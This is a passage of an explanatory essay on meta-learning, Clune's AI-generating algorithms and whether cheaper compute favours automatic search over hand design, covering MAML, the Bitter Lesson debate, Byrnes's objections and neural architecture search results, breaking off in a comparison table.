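# Automatically generated learning algorithms and environments, and whether cheap compute could make them a route to AGI

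## What does it mean to learn a learning algorithm?

Machine learning produces programs that get better at a task with data or practice. In most machine learning, training sets only the numbers inside the program, while people choose the program's structure, the formula that changes its numbers, and the tasks it trains on. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, researchers automate some of those choices with a second process that tries out ways of learning and keeps those that produce good learners. In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) proposed automating all three at once. He called the resulting process an "AI-generating algorithm" and argued that it might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any other method. AGI here means AI about as capable as people, or more so, across most intellectual work.

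### Ordinary learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer produces the output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and their connections.

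A loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses the standard example of telling cats from dogs. The network trains on 80% of a set of labelled pictures. It could reach a low loss on those pictures by memorising them, so only the loss on the remaining 20%, which it hasn't seen, measures whether it has learned to tell the animals apart.

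Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Each weight then moves a small distance against its slope. Writing θ for the weights, L for the loss and α for the step size, one step is

θ ← θ − α · (gradient of L at θ)

and training repeats it thousands or millions of times. A formula of this sort, which turns experience into changes of the weights, is an update rule.

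Reinforcement learning covers problems in which nobody can supply the right answers. An agent acts in an environment, which is a task or simulated world plus the reward that defines success. In Hoppmann and Scholz's racing game, the agent sees the track and its speed, then steers, accelerates or brakes. It receives a reward of one at the finish and zero everywhere else. A discount factor below one makes a late reward count for less than an early one, which favours driving fast. The update rule raises the probability of actions that led to more reward.

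Before ordinary training begins, someone has to choose the architecture, the update rule, the step size and the data. These choices substantially affect how well and how quickly the network learns, but training doesn't change them.

### A loop around the loop

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) starts from the textbook definition that an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. It then borrows a definition of meta-learning from Schaul and Schmidhuber, in which a meta-learning algorithm uses experience to change the learning algorithm itself, so that it learns better from further experience.

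That gives two nested processes. The inner loop is ordinary learning, one learner improving at one task. The outer loop is slower. It changes how the inner loop learns, and its measure of success is how well the learners turn out. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let ω stand for whatever the outer loop may change, and let there be M training tasks. Up to a constant factor, the problem is then

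choose ω to minimise (1/M) · Σᵢ L_outer(θᵢ(ω), validation data of task i)

where θᵢ(ω) = the weights that the inner loop reaches on the training data of task i, using settings ω

The goal is to choose settings of the learning rule, ω, so that learners trained with them do well on average over the tasks. The second line depends on ω but cannot change it, so the learner uses the same rule throughout an inner run, even if the rule is bad. The formal version assumes that the inner loop finds the best possible weights, but real inner loops stop after a fixed number of steps without finding them.

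The outer score in the top line uses validation data that the inner loop does not train on, so a rule that only makes learners memorise faster does not score better. The designer also decides when to take the score. Scoring a learner once at the end of training favours rules with good final performance, while adding up its losses along the way also favours rules that learn quickly.

The boundary of meta-learning is a matter of convention. Trying step sizes at random and keeping the best one fits the definition, but Hospedales and colleagues exclude it, reserving the term for systems that optimise the inner algorithm end to end against an explicit outer objective. They do include the single-task case (M = 1), in which the outer loop improves learning on one problem over repeated attempts.

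### One outer step, worked by hand

A simple example is a learner with a single weight θ and the loss (θ − 4)²/2. The best weight is 4, but the learner starts at θ = 0, where the loss is 8. The step size α starts at 0.1 and is the only thing the outer loop may change. To keep the arithmetic short, the same loss serves as both the training loss and the outer score.

The inner loop takes one step. The slope of the loss is θ − 4, which is −4 at the start, so the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4. The loss there is (0.4 − 4)²/2 = 6.48.

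The outer loop needs to know how that 6.48 would have differed under another step size. This is the meta-gradient, the derivative of the learner's later performance with respect to the settings of its update rule. The new weight was 4α, so it grows by 4 for each unit of α. The slope of the loss at the new weight is 0.4 − 4 = −3.6. The chain rule multiplies the two:

−3.6 × 4 = −14.4

The negative sign means that a larger step size would have left a smaller loss. With an outer step size of 0.01, α moves to 0.1 + 0.01 × 14.4 = 0.244. If a new learner then replaces the old one and starts at θ = 0, one inner step takes it to 0.976, where its loss is about 4.57. The new learner starts as far from the answer as the first one did, but it learns faster because its step size is larger.

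Repeating the outer step drives α towards 1, the value at which a single inner step lands exactly on 4. That step size works well if every future task has the same loss. If the next task instead has the steeper loss 3(θ − 4)²/2, the slope at the start is −12, so a step of size 1 moves the weight to 12 and the loss rises from 24 to 96. Hospedales and colleagues call this kind of failure meta-overfitting, meaning that what the outer loop found on its training tasks does not carry over to new ones. They describe it as relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks. An outer loop that averaged over both tasks from the beginning would settle at a step size of about 0.36, which is poor for the shallow task (a loss of about 3.3 after one step) and close to ideal for the steep one (about 0.12).

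### What the outer loop can change

The step size is about the humblest thing ω can stand for. The bigger candidates are these:

- The initial weights, from which every inner run then starts.
- The architecture, meaning how many layers there are, of what kind, and how they connect.
- The update rule itself. The outer loop may tune a small network that reads gradients and outputs weight changes, or search for a formula in readable code. It can also produce the loss that the inner loop minimises.
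- The weights of a network that goes on learning after those weights have stopped changing, because it stores what it picks up about a new task in its activations, the temporary values that pass between its units.
- The tasks, including training images, labels, the order of lessons and the settings of a simulator.

The last of these needs a safeguard. If the outer loop in the worked example could move the target from 4 to 0, it would bring the loss to zero at once, even though the learner had learned nothing. Hospedales and colleagues therefore describe set-ups in which the outer loop shapes only what the learner trains on, and the outer score comes from real, fixed data. For example, a robot controller may practise in a simulator whose physics the outer loop adjusts, but it is scored in the real world.

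*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the best-known system that learns initial weights. Its inner update rule is fixed as plain gradient descent. Each round, MAML draws a batch of tasks. For each task, it starts from the shared weights θ and takes one gradient step on a handful of examples, which gives adapted weights θ′. It then measures the loss of θ′ on fresh examples from the same task. Finally, it moves θ in the direction that lowers the sum of these losses across tasks. This sum doesn't include θ's own loss before adaptation, so θ need not perform well on any task until it is adapted.

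Finn and colleagues illustrate MAML with sine waves. Each task is a wave of random height and phase, and the network must predict its values from a few points. A network trained on all the waves together receives contradictory answers for the same input, and it still fits a new wave poorly after fine-tuning on five points. A network trained with MAML can fit a new wave from five points. It gets the shape roughly right even when all the points lie in one half of the range, so the shared weights must already encode something about waves in general.

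In the MiniImagenet test, a network has to sort pictures into five categories that were not in its training data, given one example of each. MAML reached 48.7% accuracy. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 43.6%, ordinary fine-tuning reached 28.9%, and guessing would give 20%. With five examples of each category, MAML reached 63.1%.

The one-weight learner also shows why MAML needs extra computation. If the outer loop changes the starting point instead of α, moving the start up by 1 moves the weight after one step up by only 0.9, because the slope changes too. The meta-gradient is therefore −3.6 × 0.9 = −3.24. The factor of 0.9 contains a second derivative, the slope of the slope. In a large network, such terms require an extra backward pass through the calculation. Finn and colleagues tried leaving them out, which here would mean using −3.6 instead of −3.24. Network computation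 ran about 33% faster, and accuracy on MiniImagenet hardly changed, at 48.1% with one example and 63.2% with five when the terms were left out.

Clune cites a proof that this kind of scheme can, in principle, encode any learning algorithm, but the proof doesn't help find the right settings. In practice, a single starting point has to lie within a few steps of a good solution for every task, and Hospedales and colleagues doubt that one starting point can do this for a wide range of tasks. They also report that meta-learners often perform drastically worse when the new tasks come from a different source than the training tasks.

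### Ways to drive the outer loop, and what they cost

Every kind of outer loop needs compute for inner training runs. If an outer loop takes 1,000 steps and tries each setting on 20 tasks, it needs 20,000 complete training runs. At two minutes per run, the search would occupy a single machine for about four weeks. MAML's compute needs stay manageable mainly because its inner runs are only one or a few steps long. The methods otherwise differ a lot.

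Hospedales and colleagues consider gradients through learning, the method used in the worked example, potentially the most efficient, because each inner run yields a direction of improvement for every setting at once. But the calculation has to go back through every inner step, so longer runs need more memory and computing time, and they also make the method unreliable. In the one-weight learner, for example, setting α to 2.1 makes each step overshoot. The meta-gradient is 17.6 after one inner step and about 280 billion after 100. An outer step of any ordinary size would then move α far from any useful value. The method also fails for discrete settings, such as whether a layer exists, because they have no slope.

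Evolution does not need gradients. It keeps a population of settings, trains a learner with each, copies the best settings with small random changes, and repeats. The runs can be any length, and because they are independent, they spread easily over many machines. A varied population is also less likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. However, the population has to grow rapidly with the number of settings, and Hospedales and colleagues judge that evolution generally fits large models less well than gradient-based methods do.

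Reinforcement learning can also serve as the outer loop, with the settings as actions and the finished learner's score as the reward. The outer loop raises the probability of choices that tended to precede good scores. This works even when the choices are discrete or the score has no gradient. But the learning signal is noisy, because a score gives little information about which of many choices produced it. The outer loop therefore needs many steps, each with training runs inside, and Hospedales and colleagues call the approach "typically extremely costly".

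Unlike these methods, program search looks through pieces of code or formulas, usually guided by evolution or reinforcement learning. People can read programs, and Hospedales and colleagues think that symbolic rules may transfer better to unfamiliar kinds of task than rules encoded in a network's weights. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With ten possible instructions per line, there are a million six-line programs and a trillion twelve-line ones. Most of them learn nothing, and the only general way to identify those that do learn is to run them.

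These rankings date from 2020 and compare the methods' resource requirements on a given amount of hardware. They do not show which method gains most as hardware gets cheaper.

### From 1987 to MAML

The literature on learning to learn starts with Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He argued that no small set of algorithms could capture learning, and that a system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies used to solve it. He wanted to go beyond these two levels, and the thesis describes a simple language that could extend itself under evolutionary pressure to organise itself usefully. The abstract reports that the experiments produced no concrete case of self-reference, and that the machines of the day were clearly too weak to make one likely in a reasonable time.

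According to *Learning to learn by gradient descent* (2016), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed learned update rules from 1990 on, and Schmidhuber considered networks that modify their own weights in 1992 and 1993. In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, he described a network that can, in principle, run and improve its own weight-change algorithm. *Learning to learn by gradient descent* describes this as perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but notes that its generality makes the learning rules very hard to train.

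Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained a sizeable neural network to learn. Earlier neural systems had mostly used evolutionary methods, which they considered infeasible for networks with many weights. They present gradient descent for meta-learning as new, though Hospedales and colleagues date the first proposals to 1991. Their system was a recurrent network, one whose activations at each step feed into the next. At each step it received an input to an unknown function, together with the correct answer for the previous input, and had to predict the current answer. When the function changed, the network had to work out the new one from this stream to predict well. Gradient descent, as the outer loop, adjusted the weights so that the predictions improved sooner. After that, the weights could stay fixed, and the network learned each new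 function through changes in its activations.

The result depended on the choice of network. On a set of 14 simple logical functions, two older recurrent designs failed, and Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), an architecture built to hold information over many steps, succeeded. A larger LSTM with 5,373 weights then learned to approximate any quadratic function of two variables after 35 examples. Anyone who knew the functions were quadratic could have managed with six well-chosen noise-free examples, because such a function has six coefficients. But nobody had given the network that knowledge or a method for using it. The outer loop supplied both, slowly and inefficiently. It made 25,000 passes over 128 functions, with up to 1,000 examples of each, for a total of as many as 3.2 billion presentations.

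Interest revived in the 2010s along with deep learning, when far more data and computing power were available. Hoppmann and Scholz consider MAML the first landmark among methods that adapt by gradient steps, and RL², from about the same time, the first landmark among methods that adapt through memory.

### Three pillars, and the "manual" path

In 2019 Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which combine this work with two neighbouring lines of research. They rest on what he calls three pillars: learning the architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the training environments. Research on the first two was decades old by then, but work on environments had barely begun, and he thought it the hardest of the three. Environments are included because the two-level objective averages over tasks, which somebody has to supply. If they aren't generated, researchers who use meta-learning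 must design task distributions instead of learning algorithms.

Clune contrasts this with the "manual AI approach", which has two phases. In the first, researchers discover each of the pieces that intelligence might require. He lists several dozen candidates, from convolution and attention to planning, curiosity and remedies for forgetting, and calls the list very partial. In the second, some group combines the pieces into one very complex machine. Clune thinks people overlook how hard that would be. A version of one piece may work with some pieces and fail with others, and a fault in a machine of a hundred interacting learned parts would be very hard to trace. The combinations he could cite had joined only about six to thirteen pieces. He compares the effort required to the Apollo program, and notes that researchers mostly work in small teams that publish a few papers a year. Even so, he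 thinks the manual approach has a real chance of reaching AGI first.

The distinction between the manual path and AI-generating algorithms is less sharp than their names suggest. People also choose some parts of an AI-generating algorithm, such as the kinds of artificial neuron available and the rule for keeping or discarding environments, and Clune claims only that there will be fewer of these parts. He also accepts that the manual path might turn out to need just a few simple pieces, and says that such a unification would look more like his own approach. This makes his idea hard to refute, because a simple recipe designed by hand could then count as a success for either approach. A stricter test is who chose the architecture, the update rule and the tasks. By that test, a large language model trained on human text with a hand-designed network and update rule belongs to the manual path,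 however few parts it has.

Clune rejects the label "evolutionary" for his proposal, which readers tend to apply because natural evolution is his chief example of a process that produced general intelligence. One reason he gives is that any optimiser can drive the outer loop, including meta-gradients, reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of which settings are worth trying next. Many machine-learning researchers had also already written off evolutionary methods, and he did not want them to dismiss his idea because of the label.

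## Why would cheaper compute favour automatic search over design by hand?

Clune presents AI-generating algorithms as a bet that, given enough compute, letting algorithms solve the hard design problems will turn out easier than solving them by hand. Compute here means the processing power that training or a search uses up. The pieces of his argument lie scattered through the 2019 essay. Put together, they run as follows:

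1. Learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-made ones once researchers had enough data and compute.
2. Design by hand ends in the task of combining dozens or hundreds of parts, which is very hard.
3. Evolution shows that a simple outer loop can produce general intelligence.
4. An outer loop can use as much compute as anyone gives it, while researchers' time does not grow in the same way.
5. So as the price of compute falls, the advantage moves from design by hand to search.

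From this Clune concluded, with "high uncertainty", that an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than design by hand to reach AGI first. He expected design by hand to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term. He also granted that design by hand uses compute more efficiently, which is an advantage while compute is scarce, and he left open whether enough compute would arrive in time. He would have been much more confident in his forecast if vastly more compute had appeared overnight. He thought even a 1% to 5% chance of an AI-generating algorithm reaching AGI first would justify a corresponding share of research funding.

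### What the history shows

Clune's main example is computer vision. In the early decades researchers tried to program vision directly, and it worked badly. Then they wrote formulas, such as SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), to pick out useful features of a picture, and a learning algorithm learned how to use those features. HOG cuts the picture into small cells and measures how strongly the edges in each cell point in each direction. From about 2012, neural networks that learned their own features from the pixels did better and worked on a wide variety of vision tasks. Clune sees the same sequence in speech, touch and translation, and expects it to reach "the machinery of machine learning itself".

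The best-known statement of this pattern is *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton (2019), a reinforcement-learning researcher. He argues that general methods that can use a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout 70 years of AI, and he credits the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan as if their compute were fixed, which leaves building in what they know as one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more compute becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning by self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge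 of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

This supports Clune on one point, that writing down knowledge about the world by hand is a poor choice if compute is about to get much cheaper. It gives far less support to searching for the learning algorithm itself. Sutton wants people to build "meta-methods" that can discover such knowledge, and people wrote the method in each of his success stories. The modern vision networks he describes still use convolution, a hand-designed operation that applies the same small filter at every position in an image. HOG and SIFT lost to networks whose architecture and update rule people had designed. So the vision example shows learned features beating hand-made ones, which is one level below the change Clune predicts. His best evidence for that change was architecture search, which had produced record-setting image classifiers by 2019.

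Sutton and Clune also chose examples in which the learned component beat the hand-made one, and neither counts the hand-made components that lasted. Those that have lasted so far include gradient descent, convolution and the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Neither essay includes a fair test, which would take everything people had designed by hand in a given year and count how much of it search had replaced 20 years later.

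The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He thinks human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work, where Sutton no longer counted it. People designed convolutional networks to handle objects that can appear anywhere in the frame, and learning this from data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. People also assemble the training sets, label them with what they want the system to learn, and, for most problems, pick a suitable architecture and training regime. Brooks would count all of that, along with the money and energy, as part of what a solution requires.

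This seems right as a reply to Sutton. It is a weaker reply to Clune, because he wants to automate the architecture, the training regime and the data. But people could again shift their ingenuity to the parts they would still choose, such as the range of worlds that an environment generator can build. Clune says he doesn't know what to reward the generator for and has only some ideas to try.

Brooks also doubted the price trend. He reported that some computer architects thought the doubling time for a single chip's computing power had grown from one year to twenty. A slowdown on single chips weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because chips that specialise in neural networks can also make compute cheaper. Brooks objects that people have to design such chips around one kind of network. If he is right, this is a particular problem for architecture search, because an unfamiliar architecture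 would have to compete on hardware that suits familiar ones.

### How hard is it to combine many parts?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) is more optimistic than Clune about combining parts by hand. He points to AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system, which combined an LSTM, attention, pointer networks, supervised learning and several separate reinforcement-learning techniques. People wrote all of it, except perhaps the values of some settings. But AlphaStar has about nine parts, which is within the range of six to thirteen that Clune had already acknowledged, so it does little to settle their disagreement.

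The more serious possibility, which Clune allows for, is that AGI needs only a few hand-made parts and a great deal of scale. Byrnes sees GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as strong evidence that a learning algorithm people understand can acquire a common-sense model of the world, because GPT-3's learning algorithm is simple and its objective is extremely simple. If a few parts are enough, researchers avoid the hard stage of combining many of them, and cheaper compute directly speeds up the manual path to AGI.

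Automatic search has difficulty with combinations too. Thirty parts with three variants each allow about 200 trillion designs, so a search can't try them all and has to improve a design bit by bit. But if a variant helps only alongside certain others, its score on its own is misleading. The interactions that make design by hand difficult can therefore misdirect a search as well. Clune also warns that a search which simply follows a score towards a very ambitious target usually gets stuck on poor solutions. The advantage of search is that it can test a great many combinations without anyone having to understand why one of them works.

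### Evolution as an existence proof

Clune says that learning as much as possible is the only approach we can be certain works, because Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process that started from simple replicators, produced the human mind. This shows that such a process can succeed, but not that it can do so with a feasible amount of computation. Clune himself describes the computation that evolution used as unfathomable. He predicts that researchers will identify what made evolution work and reproduce it with orders of magnitude less computation, but in 2019 that was still a hope, and nobody had yet tried to combine the three pillars.

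Byrnes accepts that evolution found the brain's learning algorithm but doubts that engineers will find theirs the same way. People who wanted flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested prototypes, rather than breeding body plans over many generations. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to a learning agent's source code, a lifetime's learning to the training run, and evolution to the engineers. The genome holds less than a gigabyte and the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, so he infers that almost everything an adult knows comes from learning within a lifetime. On this view, evolution is also evidence that a compact learning algorithm exists for people to write.

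A commenter on the post objected that machine learning, unlike aeronautics, already relies on enormous automated searches, and that its successes have come from them. Byrnes conceded that historical comparisons have limits.

### Who gains more when the price falls?

Cheap compute also helps hand-designed learners, because researchers can train larger networks on more data and get more from their own time by running more experiments in a week. It favours automatic search only if search gains more from the same fall in price.

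A simple model shows when it would. Let C be the total compute budget and S the part of it that goes on searching for a better update rule. Suppose the new rule makes each remaining unit of compute worth g units under the hand-made rule. The search then pays for itself if

g · (C − S) > C, which is the same as C > S · g/(g − 1)

If the search uses 100 units of compute and the new rule is twice as good, the search is worthwhile for any budget above 200 units. If the new rule is only 10% better, the budget has to exceed 1,100 units. So if the compute needed for the search stays fixed, a growing budget eventually favours search even when the gain is small. This happens sooner if other people reuse the rule, because the compute used to find it is spread across more users.

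But the compute needed for search, S, may not stay fixed. If rules that work on small learners fail on large ones, the search has to use learners almost as large as the final one, and S grows along with C. If search always takes half the budget, the new rule has to be more than twice as good as the old one, however cheap compute becomes. Whether falling prices favour search depends heavily on whether discoveries made at small scale hold up at large scale, and Clune's argument doesn't establish that they do.

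Clune's argument from data is better. A hand-designed learner with a fixed data set eventually gains little from extra compute, because another pass over the same examples teaches it little. An AI-generating algorithm would use compute to make new training tasks. It would also use a slow, wasteful outer loop to produce learners that need very few examples of anything new, much as evolution did. That would answer Brooks's complaint that networks may need billions of examples where a person needs a handful.

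However, agents must keep learning something new from the generated tasks. Clune observes that no amount of self-play at Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the game's world never changes. An outer loop can always use more compute, but the extra compute helps little if the environment generator is poor.

### Byrnes's case for skipping the outer loop

Byrnes expects outer loops to play some part in reaching AGI, for instance by tuning the settings of algorithms that people have designed. He thinks it unlikely that a search will do most of the design work and produce a learning algorithm whose principles nobody understands. He argues that automatic design suits programs that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated. An image classifier can process thousands of pictures a second, and no one could write out all the rules it needs to recognise a truck.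 Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and he thinks they rest on a few simple principles, such as gradient descent and the idea that things seen once are likely to turn up again.

The length of each run limits how much information a search can gain. Byrnes guesses that an early AGI algorithm would need weeks or months, perhaps over a year, to build up an understanding of the world from nothing. Suppose it takes three months, and the search trains 1,000 candidates side by side and keeps the best. Choosing one out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so four rounds a year supply about 40 bits. With a thousand times as many machines, the search could train a million candidates per round, but this would only double the information gained, to about 80 bits a year.

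By contrast, a search over toy learners that finish in two minutes can run 262,800 rounds a year. With 1,000 candidates in each round, it could collect about 2.6 million bits. In either case, a search that also uses the losing candidates' scores can collect more. Still, cheaper machines mostly allow more candidates per round, while more rounds require faster machines. This is another reason why automatic search depends so much on the results of small experiments carrying over to large learners.

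Byrnes argues that an outer loop with only dozens of bits to work with can only adjust settings within a family of algorithms that people designed. A critic in the comments cited 2021 work by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating future reward. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied one formula, containing at most 104 bits by his count, for use within what he guessed would be thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that their search language could express existing algorithms.

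There is some tension between these arguments. If learning algorithms are simple, specifying one shouldn't take many bits, and 104 bits is already enough to pick one formula out of about 2 × 10³¹. Byrnes can answer that the formula is short only because people had built everything around it. That seems a fair description of the 2021 search, but it doesn't rule out later searches generating more of the surrounding code.

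Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by blind search to run slower than one designed by hand, possibly by orders of magnitude. If a network needs to sort a list but its designers didn't know that, it has to imitate sorting with matrix multiplications, while an ordinary program would use operations built into the chip. Another commenter estimated the slowdown at well under tenfold, because designers can choose a network that suits their hardware. Neither offered a measurement. Byrnes thinks his case is weakest against a trained network that starts with broad knowledge and then keeps learning by itself, and he grants that GPT-3 does part of this.

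### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Clune has since recast his proposal around foundation models, which are large models trained on broad, mostly human-made data and used for many tasks. The phrase "in the era of foundation models" appears in the titles of his talk on AI-generating algorithms in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2025) and a workshop talk in April 2026. In May 2026 Clune announced that he had co-founded Recursive, a company that wants AI to run experiments on how to improve itself. He cited his 2019 paper and said this was likely to be the fastest path. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reports that the company stated without qualification that self-improving, open-ended AI would be the fastest path to superintelligence.

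Recursive keeps most of these premises. Its home page repeats the claim that AI-driven processes replace hand-designed methods as compute and data grow, and it adds cultural evolution to Darwinian evolution as a model. On researchers' time, co-founder Tim Rocktäschel invokes Stanisław Lem's "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. On compute, an executive of Amazon's cloud business says in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) that self-improving AI creates "compounding demand for compute" and that parallel machines can turn months of sequential research into days. However, Amazon is selling the machines, and parallel machines save time only on experiments that don't depend on each other's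 results.

The proposal's meaning has loosened, however. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" interchangeably. The 2019 definition also requires the process to generate its own training environments and start more or less from scratch. A system that improves training code against a human-written benchmark does neither.

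Starting from a foundation model does help with Byrnes's shortage of bits. A language model that proposes changes to a learning algorithm has been trained on published work about learning algorithms, so its guesses are much better than random mutations and the search needs fewer rounds. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists an early example from 2024, DiscoPOP, a training algorithm that, by the company's account, a language model discovered and wrote. But the extra information came from human text, through a network that people designed. Cheaper compute would improve that network too, so a success for this kind of search would be partly a success for design by hand.

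## Has automatic search beaten hand-designed architectures and optimisers?

By 2019, architecture search had beaten hand-designed image classifiers, and it was Clune's best evidence that year for automatic design. Other researchers found, however, that much of the gain came from choices people had made before the search began, and people designed the Transformer. Some searches have also found optimisers, the rules for updating a network's weights, that beat the standard hand-designed one in published tests, but the developers of leading language models who disclose their optimiser use one that people designed.

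### Training thousands of networks to choose one

In every architecture search, people choose a search space, a search strategy and an evaluation method. The search space is the set of networks that the search can produce. The strategy determines which of them to try next, for instance by evolution or reinforcement learning. The evaluation method scores each candidate, in the simplest case by training it fully and testing it on held-out data.

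*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) began the modern wave of this work. It used a small recurrent network, the controller, to generate designs one choice at a time. For each convolutional layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters, then which earlier layers should feed into that layer. Zoph and Le trained each design from scratch for 50 passes over 45,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification data set. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, using the cube of the design's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures as the reward. Cubing widens the gap between high accuracies, so 90% and 95% become rewards of about 0.73 and 0.86.

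Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks this way, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips that usually train neural networks. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, reports that this took two weeks, but another survey, *AutoML* (2019), reports 28 days, which would put the total between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days.

The search's best network misclassified 4.47% of the test pictures. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, and the error fell to 3.65%. DenseNet, a family of hand-designed networks, had reached 3.74% with a similar scheme, and 3.46% with a parameter-saving trick that Zoph and Le did not use. With some human help, the search had roughly matched hand design. In one run the controller also had to choose each filter's stride, meaning how far it moves across the image at each step. Its best network then did worse, with an error of 6.01% against 5.50% without that choice.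 A stride of 1 was among the options, so the larger space still included every network in the smaller one, but the search found none as good as the best from the smaller space.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) got further with evolution. It took its search space from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), which had used reinforcement learning to produce a network called NASNet-A. People fix the overall layout, a stack of repeated blocks called cells, and the search designs only two kinds of cell, one that keeps the image the same size and one that shrinks it. A cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight standard operations to each, and adds the outputs. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to fill in the two cells, counting equivalent ones separately, but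 they all produce convolutional networks of the same general shape.

The evolutionary loop keeps 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 of them at random, copies the most accurate, changes one connection or operation in the copy at random, and trains the result. It then discards the oldest network, whereas a more usual method discards the worst. Training is noisy, so under the usual method a mediocre design that once trained well by luck can stay in the population and be copied many times. If every network is eventually discarded, a design survives only if its copies repeatedly train well.

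Each search trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs over about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. Real and colleagues then stacked more of the winning cells, widened them, and trained the enlarged network, AmoebaNet-A, on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 469 million parameters, it reached 83.9% accuracy, a record at the time. The best hand-designed network in their comparison had reached 81.5% with 80 million. Part of that difference comes from size, but a version of AmoebaNet-A with 87 million parameters, nearly the same size as the hand-designed network, still beat it by 1.3 points, scoring 82.8%. The search had found the cells using small networks and a different data set, so for cells like these, at least, a discovery made at small scale carried over to a larger one.

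### From thousands of GPU-days to a few

Most of the computation went into training each candidate from scratch, after which its weights were thrown away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, avoided this by building one large network that contains every candidate, so that all candidates share a single set of weights. To try a new design, the search switches on the relevant parts of the network and uses whatever weights they already have from earlier training. Pham and colleagues report that this cut the computation by a factor of 1,000, and *AutoML* gives the search time as about ten hours on one GPU. The best network found this way had an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10. However, *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that no candidate can reach its best performance with weights that have to suit all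 of them. A candidate's score is therefore only a rough guide to how well it would do with its own weights.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, also removed the trial and error. Whether a connection should be a convolution or a pooling operation (which shrinks or smooths an image by summarising neighbouring pixels) is a discrete choice and has no slope. DARTS therefore applies all the candidate operations at once and mixes their results. Each operation o has an adjustable score s, and the connection's output for an input x is

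output = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(sₒ) / (sum of exp(s) over all the operations)

With three operations and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares p are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Small changes in the scores now cause small changes in the loss, so the scores have slopes like any other setting. DARTS alternates between adjusting the weights to lower the training loss and adjusting the scores to lower the validation loss. The score adjustment looks one weight update ahead, which makes it a one-step meta-gradient like the one worked out by hand in the first section. At the end DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares, discards the weights and trains the resulting network from scratch. On CIFAR-10 this network had an error of 2.76%. The search took about four GPU-days, and choosing among four runs took one more.

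### Random search came close

By 2019, several ingenious search strategies needed little compute. To test how much these strategies contributed, Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, picked architectures at random from DARTS's search space. Earlier papers' comparisons with random search had been very weak. Pham and colleagues tried one random architecture, and Liu and colleagues tried 8 on one task and 24 on another. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 on the first task and more than 700 on the second, with about as much compute as DARTS.

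They could test so many architectures because they stopped bad candidates early. They trained every architecture for one pass over the data, then repeatedly cut the field, each time continuing the best quarter for four times as long. In a second version, they used random architectures to train a set of shared weights, then used those weights to score thousands more and kept the best. The table gives average errors on CIFAR-10 from Li and Talwalkar's comparison. Shake-Shake is a hand-designed network, and AmoebaNet-B is a related version of AmoebaNet-A from a larger search space.

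| Network | Design method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Parameters (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | by hand | none | 26.2 | 2.56% |
| AmoebaNet-B | evolution | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55% |
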